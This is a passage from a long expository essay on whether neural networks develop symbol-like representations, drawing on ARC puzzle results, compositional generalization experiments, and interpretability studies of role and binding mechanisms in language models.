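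Each filler and each role gets its own list of numbers. Suppose yellow is (2, 1), blue is (1, 3), the role "largest" is (1, 0) and the role "smaller" is (0, 1). To bind yellow to "largest", one multiplies each number for yellow by each number for "largest", which gives a small square of numbers. Adding the squares for all the bound pairs gives the code for the whole scene:

```
yellow is largest, blue is smaller:     2  1

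1  3

blue is largest, yellow is smaller:     1  2

3  1
```

The two scenes have different codes, but adding up the colours alone gives (3, 4) for both. Multiplying a square by the numbers for "largest" recovers the shape in that role. In the first scene, this gives (2, 1), or yellow. With more complicated role vectors, the numbers look jumbled, but a similar calculation still recovers the filler exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

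Yellow is represented by the same numbers whichever role it fills, which answers the complaint that "John as the lover" and "John as the beloved" are unrelated units. But a bound pair is larger than its parts. If a filler takes 100 numbers and a role takes 10, the pair takes 1,000.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that a designer could just as easily wire a network to handle one sentence but not the same sentence with its subject and object swapped, so Smolensky's method permits systematic thought but doesn't explain it. Supporters also faced a dilemma, because the more closely a network resembled a symbol system, the easier it was to call it a mere implementation of one. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists five attempts to meet the challenge and finds it generally unclear whether they succeeded.

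Three decades later, the case for connectionism rested on working systems. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that networks now show the behaviours that once counted as evidence for symbols in the mind. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data. People are also less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. For example, both people and language models judge an argument's logic less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

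Griffiths and colleagues want to keep symbols. They borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and how it solves it. The rule "turn the largest shape red" correctly describes the problem for a person or a network, but that doesn't show that either has an internal symbol for "largest".

They also concede two points to the other side. Networks show these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems generated, such as language, mathematics and computer code, and they need far more of it than people do. Large language models train on trillions of words, while a person learns a language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million. A doubter can therefore say that the training data supplied the symbols, much as Marcus said about the syllable network.

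### GPT-4 with and without a list of objects

In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) directly tested the segregation task, dividing a grid into objects, on ARC. They gave GPT-4 the grids of 50 easy puzzles as text, row by row, and it solved 13. When an outside program listed the objects in each grid with their properties, GPT-4 solved 23.

GPT-4's reasoning improved more than its score. It correctly explained 20 of the 23 answers it got right with object lists, compared with only three of the 13 it got right without them.

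Xu and colleagues suspected that writing a puzzle as text separates the cells of some shapes. In the example puzzle, the yellow bar in the third pair is horizontal, so its three cells are next to each other in the text. The blue bar in the second pair is vertical, so five other cells come between each of its cells and the next. To test this, they built horizontal and vertical versions of the same puzzles, with 50 puzzles for each entry in the table.

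| Puzzle type | Grid as text, horizontal | Grid as text, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

The object lists removed nearly all of the penalty for vertical shapes, so finding the objects was a real obstacle for GPT-4.

The main result overstates how much object lists help on ARC as a whole. Xu and colleagues chose the 50 puzzles because the same outside program had already solved them. For each puzzle, the program also grouped the cells in whatever way worked best for its own solution, which amounts to a hint. On all 400 training puzzles, the object lists raised the number GPT-4 solved only from 81 to 97, so it still failed about three quarters of them.

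Later models have surpassed this result. Reasoning models now solve most of the harder semi-private puzzles without an outside program to find the objects. Whether they find objects in the sense Greff and colleagues meant is a separate question.

### New combinations of known commands

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2018) turned the systematicity argument into a test for trained networks. A person who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". In their test, SCAN, a network must translate short commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK.

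When Lake and Baroni chose the test commands at random, the networks got more than 99% right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself and on the other verbs in many combinations, and accuracy on commands such as "jump twice" fell to about 1%. The networks had learned what "twice" does to "walk" and "look" without learning a rule that applies to verbs in general.

Scaling did not help much in follow-up studies over the next few years. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) reports that larger models tended to fit SCAN's small training set too closely and generalize worse. Adding more example verbs to the training set helped. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues tested pretrained language models of different sizes on translating sentences into a formal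 language. When the researchers adjusted the models' weights for the task, larger models handled new combinations no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. When they put examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better than smaller ones, but still worse than smaller models with adjusted weights.

Lake and Baroni (2023) then trained an ordinary transformer to have the missing skill. They used meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems to get better at learning. In each problem, invented words had new meanings, so the network could not rely on memorised ones. It saw a few examples and had to interpret new combinations of the same words.

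After this practice, the network did about as well as people on a test with new invented words. Both gave the systematic answer about 80% of the time, and they made some of the same kinds of mistakes. The network still failed when the answers were longer than those it had practised on.

This is good evidence against the built-in version of the claim, since Lake and Baroni did not add a symbol module. It also suggests how larger models might have acquired the skill. Griffiths and colleagues note that learning to predict text is also a kind of meta-learning, because a text often introduces a pattern that the model must learn and apply a few lines later. Developers who train models on ARC-style puzzles give them more direct practice, in almost the same format that Lake and Baroni used.

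### More data or more varied data

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a training set's size from the effect of its variety. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks to identify two properties of a single object, such as its shape and colour. They left some combinations out of the training set and tested the networks on those.

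Training on four times as many images of the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on familiar ones. This gap was partly due to the test's design, because each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other. If every red object in training is a square, adding more red squares can't show whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape. Similarly, the first two pairs of the example puzzle don't distinguish "largest" from "leftmost".

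When the networks saw fewer than 10% of the possible combinations, they did no better than random guessing on the rest. When they saw 25% to 75%, they reached 60% to 80% accuracy, and above 75%, accuracy exceeded 90% on most test sets.

With enough variety, the networks came to represent an object as roughly the sum of its properties. This lets a network work out a combination it has never seen:

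```
blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle
```

Uselis and colleagues proved that if a network represented each image as an exact sum of its properties, training on two combinations for each colour and each shape would be enough for it to recognise all the others. However, their images contain one object each. With two objects, a plain sum doesn't preserve which properties belong to which object (the superposition catastrophe), so this structure alone would not be enough for ARC.

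Network size mattered in another set of experiments. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built tasks by combining a few modules from a fixed set. Each module was a table of weights. Adding the chosen modules together gave the weights of a small network, and the task was the function that network computed. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, and many more once the weighting of each module varies. The researchers trained plain networks on some combinations and tested them on others.

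With enough training tasks, larger networks consistently did better on new combinations, even though they also had more room to memorise the old ones. The best networks scored 0.95 to 1.00 on unseen tasks, where 1 means perfect prediction. They scored 0.97 in the condition closest to ARC, where the task was described only by a set of examples.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can represent every combination with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising all the combinations would take exponentially more units. This fits Gwern's argument that a general method takes fewer resources than a list once there is enough to learn. The proof does not show that training always finds the general method.

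The networks succeeded only if the training tasks covered the possible combinations of modules well. Every module had to appear in training, and no group of modules could appear only apart from the rest. Scores also fell when some modules appeared rarely. An earlier version had the stronger title *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the change to "can lead" fits these conditions. All the scaling experiments used artificial tasks, because nobody knows the full set of possible combinations in real data.

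Coverage is a problem for real training sets. Uselis and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairings of common adjectives and nouns never occur in it. Few captions mention a tiny seat or a melted apple. Larger collections usually contain more combinations as well as more repetitions, so scaling up data partly means adding variety.

### New combinations on ARC-like grids

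The experiments closest to ARC are less encouraging for small networks. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025) generates grid puzzles from 28 simple operations on objects, such as moving, rotating or recolouring them. A network receives a grid and the names of the operations to apply. In a typical test, it trains on single operations and some pairs, then must apply a pair it has not seen.

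The best of four network designs, each with about a million parameters, solved about 80% of new grids with familiar pairs of operations, but none solved more than 0.1% of grids with unfamiliar pairs. More training grids and larger networks, up to 25 million parameters, made no substantial difference. One design had extra information about which object each cell belonged to, but this was not enough to make it combine operations in new ways, and it scored zero on unfamiliar pairs.

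These networks probably failed where those of Redhardt and colleagues succeeded because they were trained on too few different sequences of operations. Extra training grids in COGITAO repeated the same sequences, and Uselis and colleagues had found that repetition adds little.

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also gave commercial models five worked examples and a new grid. In one test, some prompts included an example of the required pair of operations, while others showed each operation only alone or paired with a different one.

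| Model | Required pair among the examples | New pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| o3 | 19 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 39 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

All of these models did worse on new pairs, but Gemini 3 Pro solved more of them than o3. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers ran each prompt only once. When they replaced the names of the operations with codes, Gemini solved 18 new pairs instead of 14.

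Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues concluded that scale had not solved the problem. That was fair for the models they tested, but the best models have since become much better at related puzzles. GPT-6.2 scores about three times as high as Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles also combine rules. It would be surprising if GPT-6.2 still failed most of COGITAO's new pairs. But ARC does not separate familiar combinations from new ones, so its scores don't measure how much of the gap remains.

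## Symbol-like structure found in trained networks

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for symbols directly instead of inferring them from puzzle scores. They record the intermediate values the model computes, then change some of them to see how the output changes. They have done this with open models of up to 72 billion parameters and with small networks they trained themselves, and found representations that work much like symbols, though less cleanly than the variables in a computer program.

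### Attention heads and activation patching

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer it holds a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer contains attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head calculates how well every earlier token matches it, then copies some information from the best matches. A head can compare one kind of information and copy another. For example, it might compare words but copy only their positions.

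Some activations may vary with a role such as "largest shape" even though the network doesn't use them. Activation patching tests whether the network uses them. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies selected activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. If the copied activations encode the role and the network relies on them, the answer should change in a way the researcher can predict.

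### Three stages in Llama3-70B

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025) tested Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had played to infants. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made of randomly chosen words. The model completed the third example correctly in 95% of prompts.

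Yang and colleagues proposed that the model solves "cat dog cat, sun pen sun, key cup" in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the words before it. They copy the position of the match and leave out the word, so the result means "repeats the first word" for both "cat" and "sun".
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these roles to predict the role of the missing word, which is again "repeats the first word".
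3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word in the unfinished example that fits the role, "key", and pass it to the output.

The researchers tested this with prompts like these:

```
Prompt 1 (ABA)    cat dog cat    sun pen sun    key cup ...    answer: key
Prompt 2 (ABB)    dog cat cat    pen sun sun    cup key ...    answer: key
Prompt 3 (ABA)    cat dog cat    sun pen sun    cup key ...    answer: cup
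```

The finished examples in prompts 1 and 2 end with the same words, "cat" and "sun". In prompt 1 those words repeat the first word of the example, and in prompt 2 they repeat the second. If a researcher copies activations from prompt 2 into prompt 1 and those activations encode only the words, the model's answer should not change. If they encode the roles, the model should complete prompt 1 with "cup", which is not the right answer to either prompt.

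The model did shift towards that answer. The effect appeared in early layers at the last word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, where the first two stages should take place. Prompt 3 has the same rule as prompt 1 but swaps the last two words. Copying prompt 3's activations at the end of the prompt changed the answer only in later layers, so those layers hold the word itself.

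Yang and colleagues also found that when they switched off the most important heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Switching off unimportant heads in the same layers had this effect only once almost all of them were off.

The symbolic induction heads may serve many tasks besides this one. They were largely the same heads that earlier researchers had found to carry a compact summary of the task shown by a prompt's examples (the two measures had a correlation of 0.82). Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, also found that middle layers turn words into rule-like representations, which are more alike across different vocabularies than the representations in the outer layers.

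The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why language models, like people, reason less accurately about some content than about other content with the same logical form.

### Variety in the training data

Llama3-70B's training data and its design could each have produced these heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, separated these two influences by training networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. Their standard network was a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2, with about 90 million parameters. Each prompt contained one complete example and one unfinished example.

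They measured how far a network relied on roles with a "flip rate", which they calculated as follows:

1. They averaged the network's activations at the third word of the example over 1,000 ABA prompts, then over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same words. The difference between the averages represents the rule without the words.
2. They gave the network a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average at that position and added the ABB average. For ABB prompts they did the reverse.
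3. They counted a flip if the network now gave the answer that the other rule requires. The flip rate is the share of about 400 test prompts that flipped.

A high flip rate means the network encodes the role in a way that works with any words and controls its answer. Training on more varied data raised the flip rate in four experiments.

| What Li and Webb varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | Most varied data | Flip rate |
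|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The networks trained on 200 examples had memorised them and failed on new prompts. Networks trained with only 100 tokens, or with tokens that always had the same role, answered new prompts of the familiar kind correctly, but their flip rates were close to zero. Their solution did not depend on an abstract role. If some tokens are always A and others always B, for instance, the last word of the example is enough to identify the rule.

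This shortcut failed when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles at test time. Networks with 100 tokens and fully fixed roles then gave wrong answers, while networks with much larger vocabularies answered correctly no matter how many of their tokens had fixed roles.

Li and Webb normally measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy. When they trained the networks with the smallest vocabularies past that point, the flip rate rose sharply. These networks had first learned a shortcut and replaced it with a role code long after their scores had stopped improving.

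A larger network was more prone to this delay. On the task with 50 tokens, Li and Webb compared their standard network with one of about 500,000 parameters. The large network reached 95% accuracy much sooner, but its flip rate was then 0% and took about 6.5 times as long to rise. The small network's flip rate was already 96% when it reached the same accuracy. Li and Webb think the small network lacked the capacity for the shortcut and had to learn the role code immediately. Making a network larger without making its data more varied can therefore delay the symbol-like solution.

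They also removed features of the transformer that might help it handle symbols.

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate weights for each position outside the attention heads | 100% |
| Attention heads that compare and copy the same information | 100% |
| Attention heads with a different formula for comparing tokens | about 90% |
| Plain network without attention | 100% |

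The plain network reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer (40,000 against 20,000). It received the whole prompt as one long list of numbers, much like the simple networks that Marcus criticised, but it had the advantage of looking up every token in a single shared table. A token therefore started with the same code at every position (plus a separate code for the position), while the digits in Marcus's copying network had nothing in common. So the experiment shows that attention is unnecessary, but not that symbol-like roles can arise without any built-in sharing.

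Li and Webb acknowledge that their networks reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found. Three heads in the first layer worked as symbol abstraction heads, but the networks had no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the networks stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of their activations. If the rule was ABA, they gradually rotated the activations so that the correct word ended up in the part that feeds the output. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. They don't know how the network without attention implements its roles, or whether large models go through a similar shortcut phase.

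### Tags that bind properties to objects

ABA puzzles test whether a network can use a role, but they don't require it to keep several objects apart. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this problem, called binding, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, using short texts. One text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city, and the model has to identify Bob's city.

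Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that language models add a kind of tag, called a binding ID, to the activations of related words. If a prompt says that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, "Alice" and "France" get one tag, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get another. To answer a question about where Bob lives, the model finds the country with the same tag as "Bob". The tag doesn't depend on the name or the country.

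Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model by swapping the tags.

| Intervention | Accuracy, judged by the original text |
|---|---|
| None | 99% to 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% to 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% to 1% |
| Swap both | 97% to 99% |
| Add random numbers of the same overall size | 97% to 100% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both sets made the tags match again, and the model answered correctly. Tags from a task about coloured shapes also worked in the task about capitals, giving 71% accuracy with three people in the text, compared with 33% for random guessing.

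These tags avoid the superposition catastrophe. A transformer has separate activations for each token, so "yellow" and "six cells" can share one tag while "blue" and "three cells" share another.

Feng and Steinhardt found the tags in every sufficiently large model of the two families they examined, and their swaps worked more reliably in larger models. This supports Gwern's expectation that larger networks would learn more general methods. It doesn't contradict the result for Li and Webb's small network, because Feng and Steinhardt's models had learned from a huge variety of ordinary text, while Li and Webb compared sizes using only 50 tokens.

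Li and Webb repeated their other experiments on a binding task, with prompts like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". A flip now meant that the network gave the other person's attribute. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with every larger vocabulary. It was also 100% in a network without attention. When each token was always a name or always an attribute, as is common in real language, the flip rate fell to 44%.

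Later studies found more complicated methods. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 pairs, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". To say what Ann loves, a model can use her place in the list, the name "Ann" itself, or a direct pointer to "pie". Place worked well at the start and end of a long list but accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour in the middle, where they relied more on the other two methods. A combination of all three predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. Place in a list is an abstract index that any pair can fill, whereas the other methods depend on particular words, so the models mix symbol-like lookup with something closer to ordinary association.

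*In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports that transformers learn symbolic methods when tokens have no fixed meaning, and other methods, such as geometric ones, when tokens have fixed meanings. ARC puzzles involve both cases, because a colour's meaning can change from one puzzle to the next while a count of six cells always means six. A network that solves these puzzles may well use both kinds of method.

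Two further studies are closer to ARC's grids. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that models that read images tag an object by its location, whatever the object is. They traced binding errors, such as swapping the colours of two objects, to failures of this mechanism. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid-like layout inside language models, indexed by object and relation. Moving the activations from one cell to another changed the model's answer to match.

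### Sentences and code as filled roles

McCoy and colleagues tested whether roles and fillers capture everything a model needs from its input. They analysed OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. In all 25 layers, they replaced the model's activations for the input with values from a formula that sums role-filler pairs, as in Smolensky's tensor products. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

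The formula also let them edit one part of a sentence. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could subtract the code for "clever" as a description of the subject and add the code for it as a description of the object. The model then responded as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". On average, the 31 types of edit they tried had the intended effect about 90% of the time.

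A test of sentence memory suggests why the edits didn't always work. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the activations at its final full stop. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from GPT-OSS's real activations, and 96% from the formula's cleaner version of them. They conclude that the model has noisy symbolic structure, and argue that neural networks only approximate symbol systems. The deviations may be useful, for example for handling parts of language that don't follow strict rules.

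The method is less suited to studying ARC. McCoy and colleagues had to list the possible roles before testing for them. This is easy for subjects and objects in a sentence, but the roles in ARC change from puzzle to puzzle, and a researcher may not know which ones a model is using.

### Notes and programs that models write

The games in ARC-AGI-3 add another difficulty, because the objects change as the player moves. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that the models it tested worked out what was in a box by going back to the relevant parts of the text when asked, rather than keeping a running record as the contents changed. That works for a short text about boxes, but it may not work as well for a game that takes hundreds of moves.

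Under the standard harness, where it scored 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra handled this partly by writing notes. ARC Prize found that Astra had devised a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. In one game, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, and Astra wrote this plan:

```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours. The note means "lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to 2, then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to 1". The name "8" refers to the same object throughout, while the object's length changes from 3 to 1, so the name works like a variable in a program. Other notes recorded which screen position triggered each operation, where the player was standing, and whether it was carrying anything.

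ARC Prize calls this a shorthand that Astra made up as it played, not a full programming language. Other models wrote similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information. The notes show that Astra can describe a new game in symbols, but not how it represents the game internally. The notes also left out a good deal, since Astra scored far higher with the provider adapter.

In the PRO-LONG harness, Astra built its own tools for each game, including the maze game. These included programs that turned the screen into a description of the board and, for more complicated games, small software libraries. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, had given GPT-4 ready-made lists of objects.

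This is at most limited support for the view that networks need an outside symbolic program, because the network wrote the software and Astra scored 99.9% without a code sandbox.

### What this does to the counterargument

Yang and colleagues think their results vindicate the claim that human-like abstraction depends on some form of symbol processing, and count against the claim that developers must build it in. This is a fair reading of the ABA results. Llama3-70B has no built-in module for variables, yet it developed attention heads that act like one and could not solve the task without them.

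Li and Webb's results qualify the claim that symbols are necessary. Some of their networks did well on familiar prompts without any detectable role code, but failed when the tokens changed roles. The symbol-like solution therefore mattered most when the test differed from the training data. ARC's designers try to make every puzzle differ from the training data.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that nothing in a network's design guarantees systematic thought also still holds, because networks with identical designs learned either a role code or a shortcut depending on their training data. But varied training data may explain why some networks become systematic, a possibility Fodor and Pylyshyn did not consider.

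These experiments don't answer the objection that the training data supplied the symbols, because a program generated Li and Webb's prompts by filling slots in a rule.

### From small tasks to ARC and the largest models

The ABA task requires one relation, whether two words are the same, while even the example puzzle involves counting, comparing the counts and rejecting the rule "leftmost". Meta released Llama3-70B in 2024, when base models still failed most ARC puzzles, so symbol-like heads were evidently not enough to solve them. The large gains from training models to reason at length probably came from using such abilities over many steps, not from acquiring symbols for the first time. Nobody has tested this by comparing the same heads in a model before and after reasoning training.

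McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model with symbol-like structure may still fail on new combinations because it may form orderly role-filler codes only for combinations covered in training. A network trained on "largest shape turns red" and "smallest shape turns blue" could then have orderly codes for both but a poor one for "smallest shape turns red".

The tasks in this research are also simpler than ordinary reading. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traces how a model updates its tags when two boxes swap contents, but it tests only single swaps and objects with one-word names. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), a study of models that read images, reports that work on analogies, which are closer to ARC, is even scarcer.

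Results from open models may not hold for the strongest commercial ones. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that open models struggle to attach two bindings to a single token, as when Alice prepares some food and Bob eats it, while frontier models can. One of the paper's three possible explanations is that frontier models spread the two bindings over neighbouring tokens instead. Outsiders can't check this because the models' weights are private, so they can't patch the activations.

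The open models behind the best entries in the 2026 contest would be a better test, because they solve most of ARC-AGI-2 and researchers who have their weights could patch them during the puzzles.

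## Whether high scores show abstraction

Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of the strongest commercial models, so they have to judge how these models solve ARC by looking at their answers. A correct grid is limited evidence of abstraction, because the model may have trained on very similar puzzles or used a rule that happens to work on this grid but would fail on other grids.

### Practice on similar puzzles

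Test material can get into a model's training data and contaminate a benchmark. ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles hidden to prevent this, but Chollet and colleagues argue in their report on the 2025 competition that reasoning models can overfit even to puzzles they have never seen.

They think AI reasoning depends on "knowledge coverage" in a way human reasoning does not. In their view, AI systems of late 2025 could reliably handle a type of task if the pretraining data covered the subject well and a computer could check the answers. Mathematics, programming contests and ARC all met both conditions.

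ARC Prize sends each puzzle to a model as rows of digits, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor colours. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which are the colours those digits represent in ARC. It must have recognised the format from the digits alone, so its training data very probably contained a lot of ARC material.

Hidden puzzles do not remove this advantage, because a model can learn a great deal from the public ones:

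1. The developer trains a model on text that includes the public puzzles and perhaps many imitations.
2. The model learns that 0 is usually the background, that most rules involve shapes, symmetry or counting, and which kinds of rule the designers like.
3. The hidden puzzles have the same format and similar designers, so these habits help there too.
4. The model scores higher than an equally able solver who has never seen ARC, although no hidden puzzle has leaked.

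To solve the example puzzle, a model that has practised on hundreds of puzzles of the form "recolour the shape that is the most X" only has to work out what X is.

Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose, but they cannot measure how much it helps.

One reply is that each ARC puzzle has a new rule, which a solver must find even if it knows the format perfectly. Some practice is also part of the design, since ARC Prize publishes training puzzles to show solvers all the Core Knowledge they need. Chollet and colleagues accept much of this. They call the recent gains genuine progress and say the models have some ability to adapt to tasks slightly beyond their existing knowledge.

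The strength of the reply depends on how new the hidden rules are. If Vakde is right that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles also appears in its training puzzles, the evaluation puzzles are new mostly in how they combine those concepts. A solver still has to work out the combination, but that is a smaller step than inventing a concept.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested familiarity with the format more directly in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They replaced the ten digits in the puzzles with punctuation marks (0 became "!" and 1 became "?") and changed nothing else. GPT-5.2 scored substantially lower on the public evaluation puzzles of both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in both runs. The researchers concluded that the model had overfitted to the digits. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and punctuation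 may also be harder to process for unrelated reasons, such as how a model splits it into tokens. But the drop suggests that part of a standard ARC score depends on the notation.

### The rules that models wrote down

Beger and colleagues also checked whether models find the rule a puzzle's designer intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023. Each puzzle tests one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

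Mitchell, who had doubted that larger models would solve ARC, also worked on the new study. In 2023 she and two colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, on ConceptARC. GPT-4V did worse, and they concluded that neither model could form abstractions as people do.

In the new study, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had to produce an output grid and a rule in plain English for each of 480 test grids. The researchers classed a rule as "intended" if it captured the designer's concept, "unintended" if it fit the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to delete the top and bottom objects.

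| Solver | Rule, in short | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule fits every example by coincidence, but it produced the wrong test grid. It also treats the colour numbers as quantities, although the designers assigned them arbitrarily. For the example puzzle, the corresponding unintended rule would be "replace the most frequent non-zero digit with 2".

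The next table shows how often a correct grid came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The models read the grids as digits and could run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

o3 matched people on accuracy but reached many more of its answers in ways the designers did not intend. Its rules also mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's rules did, and objects and shapes less often.

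The human figure is less certain than it looks because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that went with people's correct grids. If all of those were unintended, the human share of unintended rules would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures instead of digits, so they could not base unintended rules on the digits.

A written rule might not describe how a model solved a puzzle, but the grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

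Accuracy could also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it solved only 5.6% of them without Python and 29.2% with it, but with Python it wrote the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini solved 5.8% of the image puzzles and wrote the intended rule for 23.5%. Both models often understood a puzzle but failed to draw the answer, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid.

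These models date from 2025, and nobody has published the same classification for the models that now score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Ten test grids for each rule

A rule that works by coincidence on one test grid should fail on others. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build a stricter test. Its software assembles a puzzle from a scene, a selector that picks out objects and an action to perform on them. For the example puzzle, the scene would be a few coloured shapes, the selector "largest" and the action "recolour red". The software can then produce any number of grids that follow the same rule.

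A set of 1,600 new puzzles has 100 for each ConceptARC concept. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids. The set's creators checked every puzzle by hand and repaired the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

Eight open-weight reasoning models solved 31% of the new test grids on average, compared with 54% on the original ConceptARC. The gap could come from contamination, because the original puzzles have been public since 2023, or the new puzzles may be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the answer is a set of coloured stripes drawn over the input, whereas the original answer was usually a separate bar.

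The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. Impossible puzzles can't explain much of that shortfall, because on 69% of puzzles each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model.

The 23% figure is still hard to interpret without human scores. A person who gets each grid right 90% of the time, with random slips, would get all ten right only 35% of the time. If Qwen's errors had been spread evenly over all the grids, it would have completed about 1% of the puzzles. It completed far more, so it handled some rules reliably and others poorly.

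Qwen solved 83% of the grids about finding a centre, but only 40% of those about putting objects in order and 33% of those about counting. These weaknesses are relevant to the example puzzle, which depends on comparing sizes.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained an 18-million-parameter network from scratch on the new puzzles. It solved 17.6% of the test grids with three examples per puzzle and 77.4% with 24. With 24 examples, it also completed 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the reasoning models. By Chollet's definition, this result is weaker than it appears because the network needed eight times as many examples.

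Finally, they looked for signs of abstraction inside the models. They recorded Qwen's activations after it had read a puzzle's examples, then compared a reference puzzle with one that had the same action and one that had a different action. At the best layer, the puzzle with the same action was closer to the reference 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the model groups "recolour" puzzles together even when the scenes and the rules for choosing an object differ. The researchers did not test whether changing these activations changed the answers, so the model may not use this grouping to solve puzzles.

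### Five uses of the same rule

A person who understands the rule "turn the largest shape red" can do more with it than fill in one grid. *PotARCin*, by three members of the ConceptARC team, tests five other uses of such rules.

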